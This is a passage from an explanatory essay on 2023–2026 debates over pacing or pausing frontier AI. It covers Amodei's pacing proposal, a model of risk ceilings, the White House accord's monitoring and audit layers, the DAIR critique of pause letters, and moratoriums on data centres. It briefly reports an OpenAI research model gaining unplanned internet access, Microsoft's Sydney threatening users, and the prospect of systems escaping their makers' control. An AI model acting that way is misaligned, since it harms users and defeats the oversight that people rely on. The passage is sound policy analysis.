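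Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, outsiders would confirm that they had done so, and progress would "still seem fast".

### Where the rival leaders agreed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote in a post that the programmer Manton Reece reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same employee-like access and would have more to share soon. He did not say how much slower OpenAI would go. Later that month he said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time, as Basu recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns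 day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

Elon Musk replied only "Dario is right", without committing his company xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly, though Goertzel describes his agreement as more cautious. The investor Michael Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. He also notes that Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared.

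President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. On 14 September he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Three days later, the writer Aldo Grech (2026) observed in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had just endorsed, that the industry needs to slow down. Amodei's plan depends partly on the government for coordination, and Trump had refused.

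### Six rules for pacing a company

"Adequate time" could mean two weeks or five years. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares six rules that would specify what pacing requires. Four come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adds two variants. All six govern how a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable (capability research) and making them safer (safety research).

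| Rule | What the company must do | What a regulator must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Give customers and safety research minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% and 25%; capability research gets the rest | How the company classifies its computing; the safety research it publishes |
| Pause, customers only | Use all computing power to serve customers | That no computing trains or improves models |
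| Pause with safety research | Stop dedicated capability research and move its share to safety | That capability research has stopped and that "safety" computing really does safety research |
| Lag on research models | Use only older models, for example from nine months earlier, to help with capability research | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety; leave capability research alone | How the company classifies its computing; the safety research it publishes |
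| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a set level, for example 1% per company, slowing down when necessary | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

Evaluators with employee-like access could probably see which model researchers were using, or whether a training run was under way. They would find it harder to judge whether a company labels its work accurately, since an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. A risk ceiling would be the hardest to enforce, because nobody can measure the monthly probability of catastrophe and assessors would have to rely on opinion. But it is the only one of the six that limits danger directly. Fixed shares of computing power would let the regulator work out when new capabilities will arrive, but not how dangerous they will be.

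Gan asks whether a regulator could promise two things at once: that the risk will stay below a ceiling, and that no stage of development will come more than a year late, so that a foreign rival does not overtake. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's figures for this period, which at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. At any moment the danger is

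monthly hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of operating a model as capable as the current one, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. A hazard of 0.05 a month means roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe in that month.

Under Gan's formula, going slower raises the total risk unless safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Slower progress lowers the danger in a given month, but the company still takes every step in the end, and people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. The formula is in effect a mathematical version of Amodei's question about 2023, which was what to do with the extra time.

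The main result follows from a short calculation. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the last model in the period would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. Gan's ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492, about 57 times lower, so S must reach the natural logarithm of 57, or about 4.05. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, S would grow by about 0.236 a month, and the company would need

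4.05 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

Safety research can take at most 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the permitted year of delay. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30), no rule can satisfy both promises.

Above that level, Gan shows that a policy of learning first and developing later can work. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in the meantime, it needs only an eighth of its computers for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.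 They get no service until the 30 months are over. If better evidence showed that safety research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%.

Gan's example of successful pacing therefore starts with a year in which capabilities do not improve. That pause is closer to what supporters of a halt want than to what Amodei describes, although it has a fixed end.

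All the percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule, that its computing power keeps growing regardless, that what researchers learn from today's models still protects people from much stronger ones, and that the danger ends when the period does. Gan models the rival only as a one-year deadline, so it never reacts. Gan derives the productivity of safety research, on which all the results depend, from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Other forecasters put the risk at full speed far lower, but using their estimates would not change the 57% and 69% thresholds, because Gan's ceiling would fall in proportion.

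### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI has briefly paused some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses are evidence that a company can stop on its own for a week or two despite the competition, but they provide little evidence about whether it could sustain a year-long pause.

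On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control they agreed frontier developers should have: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees all of it. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

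None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. An outside auditor could also check whether controls work without the continuing, employee-like access that Amodei asked for, although he later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps". At the time of the accord, he told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reports.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. He also outlined a federal law, which as of early December 2026 was still only his own outline. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier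 more generally. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, which puts him against any new attempt at a moratorium on state AI laws like the one the Senate rejected in 2025.

### The race that pacing leaves running

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believed that companies can build it safely. In June, his company had said that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. The two statements are consistent only if he is ruling out a pause that others do not join, or one with no planned end.

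Those who want a halt think that slowing down leaves the real problem in place, because companies would still be competing to build the same thing, and each would still lose by being more careful than the others. Anthropic's strategy is to stay at or near the front and show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy also pulls competitors towards superintelligence, and considers it a poor trade-off because even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

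In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reads Amodei as suggesting that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that much would take many years, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. In Gan's model, which uses the AI Futures Project's estimates, a Chinese rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped. Even the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain could then use up the whole lead, unless export controls on chips held China back or China slowed down as well.

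Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. This last resort looks much like the pacing that Amodei wants from the start.

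## Why leading AI-ethics researchers rejected the pause letters

Supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing disagree about how far to slow down, but both worry that AI systems may become too capable for anyone to control. Several of the best-known AI-ethics researchers think this is the wrong thing to worry about. They first argued this in response to the March 2023 letter, which cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to support its opening sentence. On 31 March, a few days after the letter became public, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded.

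### What the four authors accepted, refused and wanted

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. It names three harms, all quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The first is that companies exploit workers and take other people's data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a handful of firms. The second is that synthetic text and images reproduce prejudice and make public information less reliable. The third is that power is concentrated among a few people, which makes societies less equal.

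The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they pointed out that they had made some of these recommendations first, such as provenance and watermarking. Provenance systems record where a picture or text came from, and a watermark is a signal in the output that lets software recognise it as machine-made.

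The letter's signatories wanted to give society time to adapt to the disruption they expected AI to bring. The four researchers replied that nobody has to adjust to whatever "a few privileged individuals" decide to build, and that the race towards larger models is not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

| Subject | Pause letter | Statement by the four |
|---|---|---|
| Training beyond GPT-4 | Stop for at least six months | No position |
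| Synthetic media | Provenance and watermarking | The same |
| Openness | Audits by independent experts | Disclosure of training data and model design |
| Liability | Liability for harm that AI causes | Companies answer for what their products produce |
| Workers | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders"; laboratories and outside experts write the safety rules | The people whom the systems affect most |

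The four objected to the letter's reasons and priorities, not to the pause itself. On Twitter, Bender called the proposal "something like a truce amongst the AI labs" and was glad that the signatories had asked about machine-made propaganda, but she called their questions about nonhuman minds and the loss of control "unhinged". Mitchell did raise one practical difficulty with the pause, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

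Other critics of the industry objected to the pause itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called it a feel-good measure in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They thought it distracted from harder decisions, such as whether to tax AI companies to fund the arts.

The four researchers had advised against building ever larger models in 2021, so a six-month halt would have given them part of what they wanted. They probably cared more about the reasons for a halt, because those reasons influence the laws that follow. A legislator who fears losing control of AI will fund tests for dangerous abilities, while one who fears exploitative companies is more likely to start with labour and privacy law.

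### A mind or a text predictor

The signatories of the 2023 letter warned of "ever more powerful digital minds". The four thought this sounded like advertising for the companies the letter was supposed to restrain. People who believe GPT-4 is a mind have reason to fear it, but also to buy it, confide in it and trust its answers. Bender and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that people read meaning into fluent text.

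The letter's references support this complaint. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) bases the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" on two papers about GPT-4. OpenAI, which sells the model, wrote one. Researchers mostly at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wrote the other, which reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Johnson's doctoral thesis on AI evaluation, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), recounts the criticism that followed. Some researchers argued that sudden jumps in ability came from the choice of metric, and others that skill with language does not prove skill at reasoning.

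Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, defended the letter's citation of *Stochastic Parrots*. He told Reuters that citing researchers implies only that they endorse that particular sentence, not the letter. But the sentence is about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and Bender and colleagues had good reason to feel misused, because they had argued that language models understand nothing.

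Pause supporters have a better reply. They can say that a system can be dangerous without having a mind, as the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in the comments under Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The ghosts in the video game Pac-Man presumably have no desires, but they still hunt down the player's character. Arvan thought the important question was whether anyone can predict and control a system's behaviour, and Microsoft had plainly not expected its chatbot Sydney to threaten users. A graduate student replied that Sydney had been acting out stories in response to particular conversations, and that users could simply close the session. That was a fair point about the chatbots of 2023, but it is much less reassuring when applied to the AI agents of 2026, such as those in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

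Johnson thinks the two sides judge machines differently. Functionalists compare what a system does with what a human would do. Constructivists ask who built it, from what material, and what happens when people use it in a particular place. Johnson stresses that the two approaches are compatible. GPT-4's makers could have exaggerated its intelligence, and its successors could still become hard to control, and evidence for one claim does little to refute the other.

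### Who answers for the harm

When people hear that an algorithm refused someone a benefit, they may forget to ask which official bought the software and chose to rely on it. The four researchers thought that talk of autonomous AI encouraged the same mistake on a much larger scale. Saying that "AI" disrupts democracy makes the disruption seem like bad weather, something to prepare for, whereas naming the companies responsible makes it clear that governments can tell them to stop.

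Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher at Northeastern University, made this argument by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, as supporters of a halt often do. People who discuss nuclear weapons, she said, never suppose that the bombs decide anything, and talk instead about the governments that make the weapons and might use them. She was speaking on *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), an episode of the podcast that Bender presents with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research. Hanna added that what an agent can do depends on what somebody has connected it to and how much control they have given up, so the decisions to examine are those of the officials and companies that make the connection.

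A supporter of a pause can accept nearly all of this. The 2023 letter blamed the laboratories for an "out-of-control race" and asked for liability rules, and under Sanders and Casar's bill, people could go to prison. A person can also be responsible for something that acts on its own. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the damage it does because the keeper may be unable to control it.

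But liability and control are separate problems, because knowing whom to blame would not help anyone switch off a system that had escaped its makers. The four researchers' argument is a good correction to the way many people talk about AI, but it does not show that a loss of control is impossible.

### Longtermism and TESCREAL

The four were not surprised that the letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which they called a longtermist organisation, but they were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. Longtermism is the view that moral choices should depend mainly on their effects on the far future. Many effective altruists hold this view, and they usually defend it by calculating expected value, multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability.

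The numbers quickly become extreme. A figure that Bender ridicules on the podcast, and that goes back to Nick Bostrom, puts the number of possible future lives at 10⁵⁸, most of them digital. Suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 10⁴⁰. Its expected value is

10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives,

which is about 125 million times the present population of the world. No hospital, labour law or anti-discrimination rule could compete with that.

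Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make three objections to this reasoning in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch. First, its probabilities are experts' opinions about something that has never happened, and writing them as percentages makes them look like measurements. Second, the method favours dangers with a short causal path. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and weakened democracies might then fail to cooperate against some later threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues find this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but longtermists give it far less attention. Third, the calculation leaves out rights, so it excludes from the start the view that no benefit elsewhere can justify violating basic rights.

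The last point is the strongest. The first proves less than Loi and colleagues suggest, because decision theorists have worked with personal probabilities since at least the 1950s, and a government planning for a new kind of pandemic has nothing better to use. Loi and colleagues also concede the longtermist claim that future people matter.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group longtermism with six other ideologies under an acronym they coined, TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human bodies and minds), extropianism (an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon surpass humans and transform the world), cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and merging with machines), rationalism (here, the online community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky), effective altruism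 and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the announcement of a public conversation between the two, these ideologies increasingly influence how people and policymakers think about AGI. Gebru and Torres trace them to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that the people most excited about AGI and the people most afraid of it largely come from the same movements, and that both groups helped start the race to build it.

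Their paper came out in 2024 in the journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) interviewed the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

One argument in the paper does not depend on anyone's ideology. As Globaia summarises it, AGI's builders define the term in incompatible ways, and a system meant to do any task in any circumstances cannot be tested as engineers test other products. Engineers can check a bridge against the load it is specified to carry, but a machine that does everything has no such specification. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to stop large training runs, similarly say that testers will miss the dangers nobody has thought of. Gebru and Torres conclude that people should build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose,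 which in practice is fairly close to a ban on superintelligence.

The critique of longtermism has an obvious gap as an objection to the pause, since one can worry about extinction without caring about 10⁵⁸ digital people. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive now, the expected loss is 80 million lives, about the death toll of the Second World War, without counting anyone unborn. The 2023 letter didn't mention future generations. Showing where an idea came from or who paid for it also doesn't show that it is false. PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. That is a reason to read the letter suspiciously, but it isn't evidence about whether large training runs are safe.

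### Rules that could apply now

The most practical argument the four researchers made was that governments already knew enough to act. Governments could make companies disclose their training data, and protect the people who clean up that data, without a theory of superintelligence. Rolling Stone India describes content moderators in Kenya who read and watched accounts of murder, rape and child abuse so that ChatGPT would learn to recognise such material. Some took home as little as $1.32 an hour and reported severe trauma. A pause on training more powerful models would not have helped them, because OpenAI could have kept selling the product they had worked on.

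Gebru also doubted that companies would restrain themselves. "We need regulation and we need something better than just a profit motive," she said in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). The March letter had called first for voluntary restraint.

Pause supporters can point out that they asked for many of the same rules. The March letter called for new regulators, outside audits, watermarking and liability, and Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. In October 2023 his institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published another open letter, on licensing AI, aimed at both present and emerging harms. But the March letter did not address the treatment of the workers behind the models, and agreement on measures such as watermarking does not make up for that omission.

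Their second reply is that courts award damages only after somebody has suffered harm, so liability works only if there are survivors to sue and a company left to pay. Liability is good enough for ordinary harms, and probably better than a pause. But if Scher and colleagues are right that the worst accident would be irreversible, liability would be useless against it, and governments would need some way to stop the work beforehand. A legislature could pass both kinds of law, and the distraction claim concerns whether it would find the time.

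### Other responses in 2023

Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, responded similarly to the March letter. She expected Google and Microsoft to dominate the American market and many creative workers to lose their jobs, and said that companies were exaggerating what their products could do. She objected that a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". An example of such enforcement came a month earlier, when the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, warned AI companies not to make false claims about their products.

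Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut disagreed with the letter for a different reason. The letter cited a paper she had co-written on AI as an existential risk, but that paper was about present-day systems, which could already influence decisions on climate change or nuclear war. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such dangers worse. She took the risk of catastrophe seriously but thought the signatories had misjudged its source. She also found it "pretty rich" for Elon Musk to warn of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had increased on Twitter since he bought it.

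Two other well-known responses, often mentioned together with these, were about a different text, the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 sentence on extinction. The AI Now Institute records that Meredith Whittaker, by then president of the messaging service Signal and chief adviser to AI Now, mocked it as technology leaders overpromising their product. She also observed that some of the signatories had the power to stop the work themselves. This was a fair criticism of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had signed in May, but it would not have applied to most of the people who signed in March. Johnson reports that Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, called the May statement "openly regulatory interference", meaning that it served the companies' interest in shaping the rules.

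Neither Whittaker's mockery nor Bryson's accusation is an argument against a pause, since the May signatories hadn't proposed one.

### AI-ethics researchers who signed

Some AI-ethics researchers did sign the March letter. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the early list, includes Jeroen van den Hoven, the founding editor of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*; Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI; and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. It also includes several scholars who study technology critically from the social sciences and humanities, among them Jack Stilgoe of University College London, Peter Asaro of the New School and David Golumbia of Virginia Commonwealth University.

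A name on this list is weak evidence that the person signed the letter or agreed with all of it. Somebody added Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed, and the copy lists some people twice. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that pranksters had added names before it improved its checks, but said that the signatures at the top were genuine. It also accepted that not all the signatories agreed with the whole letter. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed, allowed for this with separate questions on whether the letter reflected the signatory's own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether one would happen.

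The clearest case is Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, whose signature on the pause letter Daily Nous also reported. Lazar sat on the executive committee of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which had published *Stochastic Parrots* in 2021. Later in 2023, that committee and more than 250 members of the FAccT community signed a statement on AI harms and policy. In it, they told policymakers that research had already produced ways to design, audit or resist AI systems, and asked them to use these fully. Gebru signed as well, according to VentureBeat. She and Lazar had taken opposite sides on the pause letter but agreed on what governments should do about AI already in use. Another signatory, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both deserve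 urgent attention.

This mixture helps explain why two recent works give opposite accounts of the field. Roytburg and Miller report "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium among both safety and ethics researchers, while Johnson reports that many AI-ethics researchers expressed outrage. Roytburg and Miller cite no source for their claim. Their other evidence of common ground includes the founding of DAIR, the organisation that published the best-known statement against the letter. They seem to have counted every critic of unrestrained AI development as a supporter of the moratorium.

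Johnson, however, writes of "the Pause letters" in the plural and includes the extinction statement, so some of the outrage concerns a text that did not ask for a pause. The outrage also comes from people who published their opinions, and they tend to be less calm than others in their field. Neither account rests on a survey of AI-ethics researchers. Johnson does cite a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, in which 36% thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. These are Bender's colleagues, but they are not a sample of people who work on ethics. "Outrage" fairly describes the reaction of the field's most prominent voices, but there is little evidence about the rest.

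### The position since 2025

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term for various technologies. They argue that enthusiasts and people who predict doom promote the same story, that the technology is immensely powerful and inevitable. The book describes one of Senator Chuck Schumer's 2023 forums on AI, where he asked participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Bender and Hanna recommend asking who profits from each product, strengthening workers' bargaining power, and refusing and ridiculing products that deserve it.

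AlgorithmWatch is more conciliatory. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and would borrow forecasting methods from other fields, as long as these leave room for justice and autonomy. They take no position on a pause. They want assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, investigations of data centres and working conditions, and research on how systems fail in particular places, such as the regional elections in Germany where safeguards failed to protect local candidates.

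They also reject the assumption that AGI is inevitable. They see it as a possible result of policy, which governments could promote or avoid. They mean this as a criticism of longtermists, but people who want to ban superintelligence would surely agree, because a ban makes sense only if superintelligence is avoidable.

In late April 2026 Senator Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI with Tegmark, the AI-safety researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Bender, Hanna and Maréchal went through the recording on their podcast on 4 May. They were disappointed mainly because they had considered Sanders an ally. Maréchal had been impressed by an event he held a few weeks earlier, where leaders of nurses', teachers' and car workers' unions described what automation was doing to their members. Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres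 only in passing at the April panel. Maréchal blamed the assumption that an enemy's enemy must be a friend, as well as the money that effective altruists were putting into congressional primaries and fellowships.

Their case against the panel depends a good deal on their view of the technology. Bender said that superintelligence would never happen. When Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, Hanna called it "bullshit". Figures Anthropic published for Claude a month later largely support Krueger's claim, at least for that company. Hanna's question about whether good scores on coding tests carry over to real work was better founded, since companies often set the tests themselves and reveal little about their training data.

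Bender raised a different objection to the international treaty that Sanders wants. She said that nuclear treaties are promises by governments about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would be about private companies. This is true but not much of an obstacle, because under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments phased out ozone-damaging chemicals that private companies had made.

Maréchal sees the technology industry's growing hold over the US government as the gravest danger, and Hanna likewise wanted Sanders to concentrate on the companies' power, whether or not they ever build a superintelligence. People who hold this position can still support halting AI development. In 2023, Myers West had asked for regulation and enforcement. By 2025, when AI Now helped to organise a public statement in response to President Trump's AI plan, she went further and wanted ordinary people to help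 decide whether anyone uses AI at all, and on what terms, according to the AI Now Institute. If the public may decide against using AI, it can have reasons to halt development that do not depend on superintelligence.

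## Calls for a halt based on labour, rights and the environment

Some critics want to stop or shrink AI development for reasons that would hold even if AI never became much more capable than it is now. They include environmental groups, human-rights organisations, people who live near data centres and a few researchers who study language models. Most of their 2026 proposals also mention the loss of human control, but usually as one reason among several.

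### The harms they want to stop

A data centre that draws 20 megawatts day and night, a threshold in Sanders's data-centre bill, uses as much electricity as about 16,000 American homes. The Guardian's Dharna Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, cites a Bloomberg analysis which found that power costs had risen by 267% in five years in some regions with many data centres. That figure is for wholesale prices in the worst-affected places, and household bills have gone up much less. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, estimates that on current trends data centres could use up nearly half of the emissions that US climate targets allow the power sector. Many data centres also need a great deal of water for cooling, which has caused disputes in areas prone to drought.

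The evidence on jobs is weaker so far. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsors the bill in the House, said that AI was responsible for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the roughly 20 million people whom American employers lay off or dismiss each year. The count leaves out people whom companies would have hired without AI. AI can also weaken workers' bargaining position without replacing them, because an employer who can credibly threaten to replace staff with software has less reason to raise their pay.

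Writers and artists also complain that companies copied their work without permission to train systems that now compete with them. Ocasio-Cortez also objects to surveillance, and told reporters that the US immigration agency, ICE, had worked with AI companies to monitor Americans. The profits from AI go to a small number of companies, which can spend some of them lobbying against new rules.

Most of these harms have a narrower remedy than a halt. Regulators could make data centres pay for the power plants they need, and legislators could require companies to license the work they copy. In March 2026 technology executives pledged at the White House to protect households from higher electricity bills, though critics told the Guardian that the pledges were unenforceable. Supporters of a halt say that companies have been able to block or evade narrower rules because they can keep building while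 Congress argues, and they want a halt to remove that advantage.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders's bill of March 2026 would change what happens when Congress fails to act. Building would stop at once and could resume only if Congress passed a new law expressly ending the moratorium. AI companies, which now gain from every year without legislation, would have to lobby for a law instead of against one.

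The sponsors set demanding conditions for ending the moratorium. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the laws must ensure that AI does not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. Almost any large new customer can raise electricity prices, so the moratorium might never end if that condition were read literally, but Congress would decide whether its laws were good enough. Some of the bill's backers doubt that any law could be good enough. Mitch Jones of Food and Water Watch, an environmental organisation, said nobody had yet determined whether the industry can ever operate in a way that sufficiently protects people.

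The bill would also bar American companies from selling AI computing hardware to any country without laws that keep AI safe, protect workers and prevent damage to the environment. The United States has no such laws, and few of its allies would clearly qualify, so at first the ban might stop most exports. The sponsors want it to prevent other countries from winning the AI race after the United States drops out.

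The reasons given in the bill's findings overlap with those of AI-safety researchers. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. It also cites both men's warnings of catastrophic risk. Relying on their job forecasts is awkward for anyone who thinks AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, because less capable products would replace fewer workers.

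In December 2025, Food and Water Watch led more than 200 groups in asking Congress for a national moratorium on data centres. Sanders was the first legislator to support them. Two other progressives, Representatives Maxwell Frost and Pramila Jayapal, had joined by March, but neither party's leadership had.

Congress has done little with the bill. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists Sanders as the only Senate sponsor and no action after the bill went to the Commerce Committee on 25 March. The House version followed on 24 June and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, presumably because of its export clause, to Foreign Affairs (LegiScan, *US HB9442*, 2026). Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends, as will the bill to ban superintelligence. Democrats regained control of Congress in the November 2026 elections (Australasian Lawyer, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, 2026),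 so a new version could at least get a hearing. It would still need the votes of many Democrats who have never supported a moratorium, and President Trump could veto it.

### Towns and states

Local governments have gone much further than Congress, partly because they already control land use. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, voted for a one-year moratorium after residents protested against a developer's plan for a large data centre near the city's drinking-water wells. The developer withdrew its application. Noor reports similar temporary bans in Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina.

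By March 2026, about a dozen US states were considering moratoriums on data centres. That April, Maine's legislature passed one for data centres above 20 megawatts, which would have been the country's first statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that needed the jobs.

The AI Now Institute has been helping local campaigners. In December 2025 it launched a report on using policy to stop data-centre expansion, with a panel of organisers. It also lists testimony by its staff to Philadelphia's city council and to Congress. In May 2025 its co-director Amba Kak told a House committee that Congress should not bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. That position supports the campaigns against data centres, which need state and local governments that are free to act.

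### Jobs, tax revenue and building elsewhere

The Maine veto shows how strong the local economic objection can be. Construction crews may spend years on a large data centre, and building-trades unions have generally welcomed the work. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, gets more than a third of its general revenue from taxing them. A county that turned them away would have to raise other taxes or cut services.

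Opponents reply that a finished data centre employs few people for its size, often about a hundred, and that many states exempt its equipment from sales tax. This argument is strong where a local government would give away most of the revenue, but weak in Loudoun. Whether the benefits outweigh the costs depends on the terms a local government can negotiate. Even a temporary moratorium could help it get better terms, as long as the developer cannot easily go to the next county.

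A developer that abandons one site can often build elsewhere. The company that withdrew from St. Charles remained free to apply in other towns. Its withdrawal may satisfy residents who were worried about their own water, but it does not help people worried about emissions or jobs, because the same chips will do the same work in another town. A national moratorium would prevent this inside the United States but could drive construction abroad, perhaps to countries with dirtier electricity and weaker labour law.

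The sponsors' answer is the export clause. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, and although most are made in Taiwan, US export law already covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A country that wanted to take over the building boom would therefore struggle to get the chips it needed. However, the clause would not affect chips that are already abroad, and it would give China and others a stronger reason to make their own.

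A moratorium on construction would also leave existing models running and all current surveillance contracts in force. The bill would bar upgrades too. How soon companies ran out of capacity to train new models would depend on what counts as an upgrade, because replacing old chips with newer ones can greatly increase a building's computing power.

### The civil-society call of September 2026

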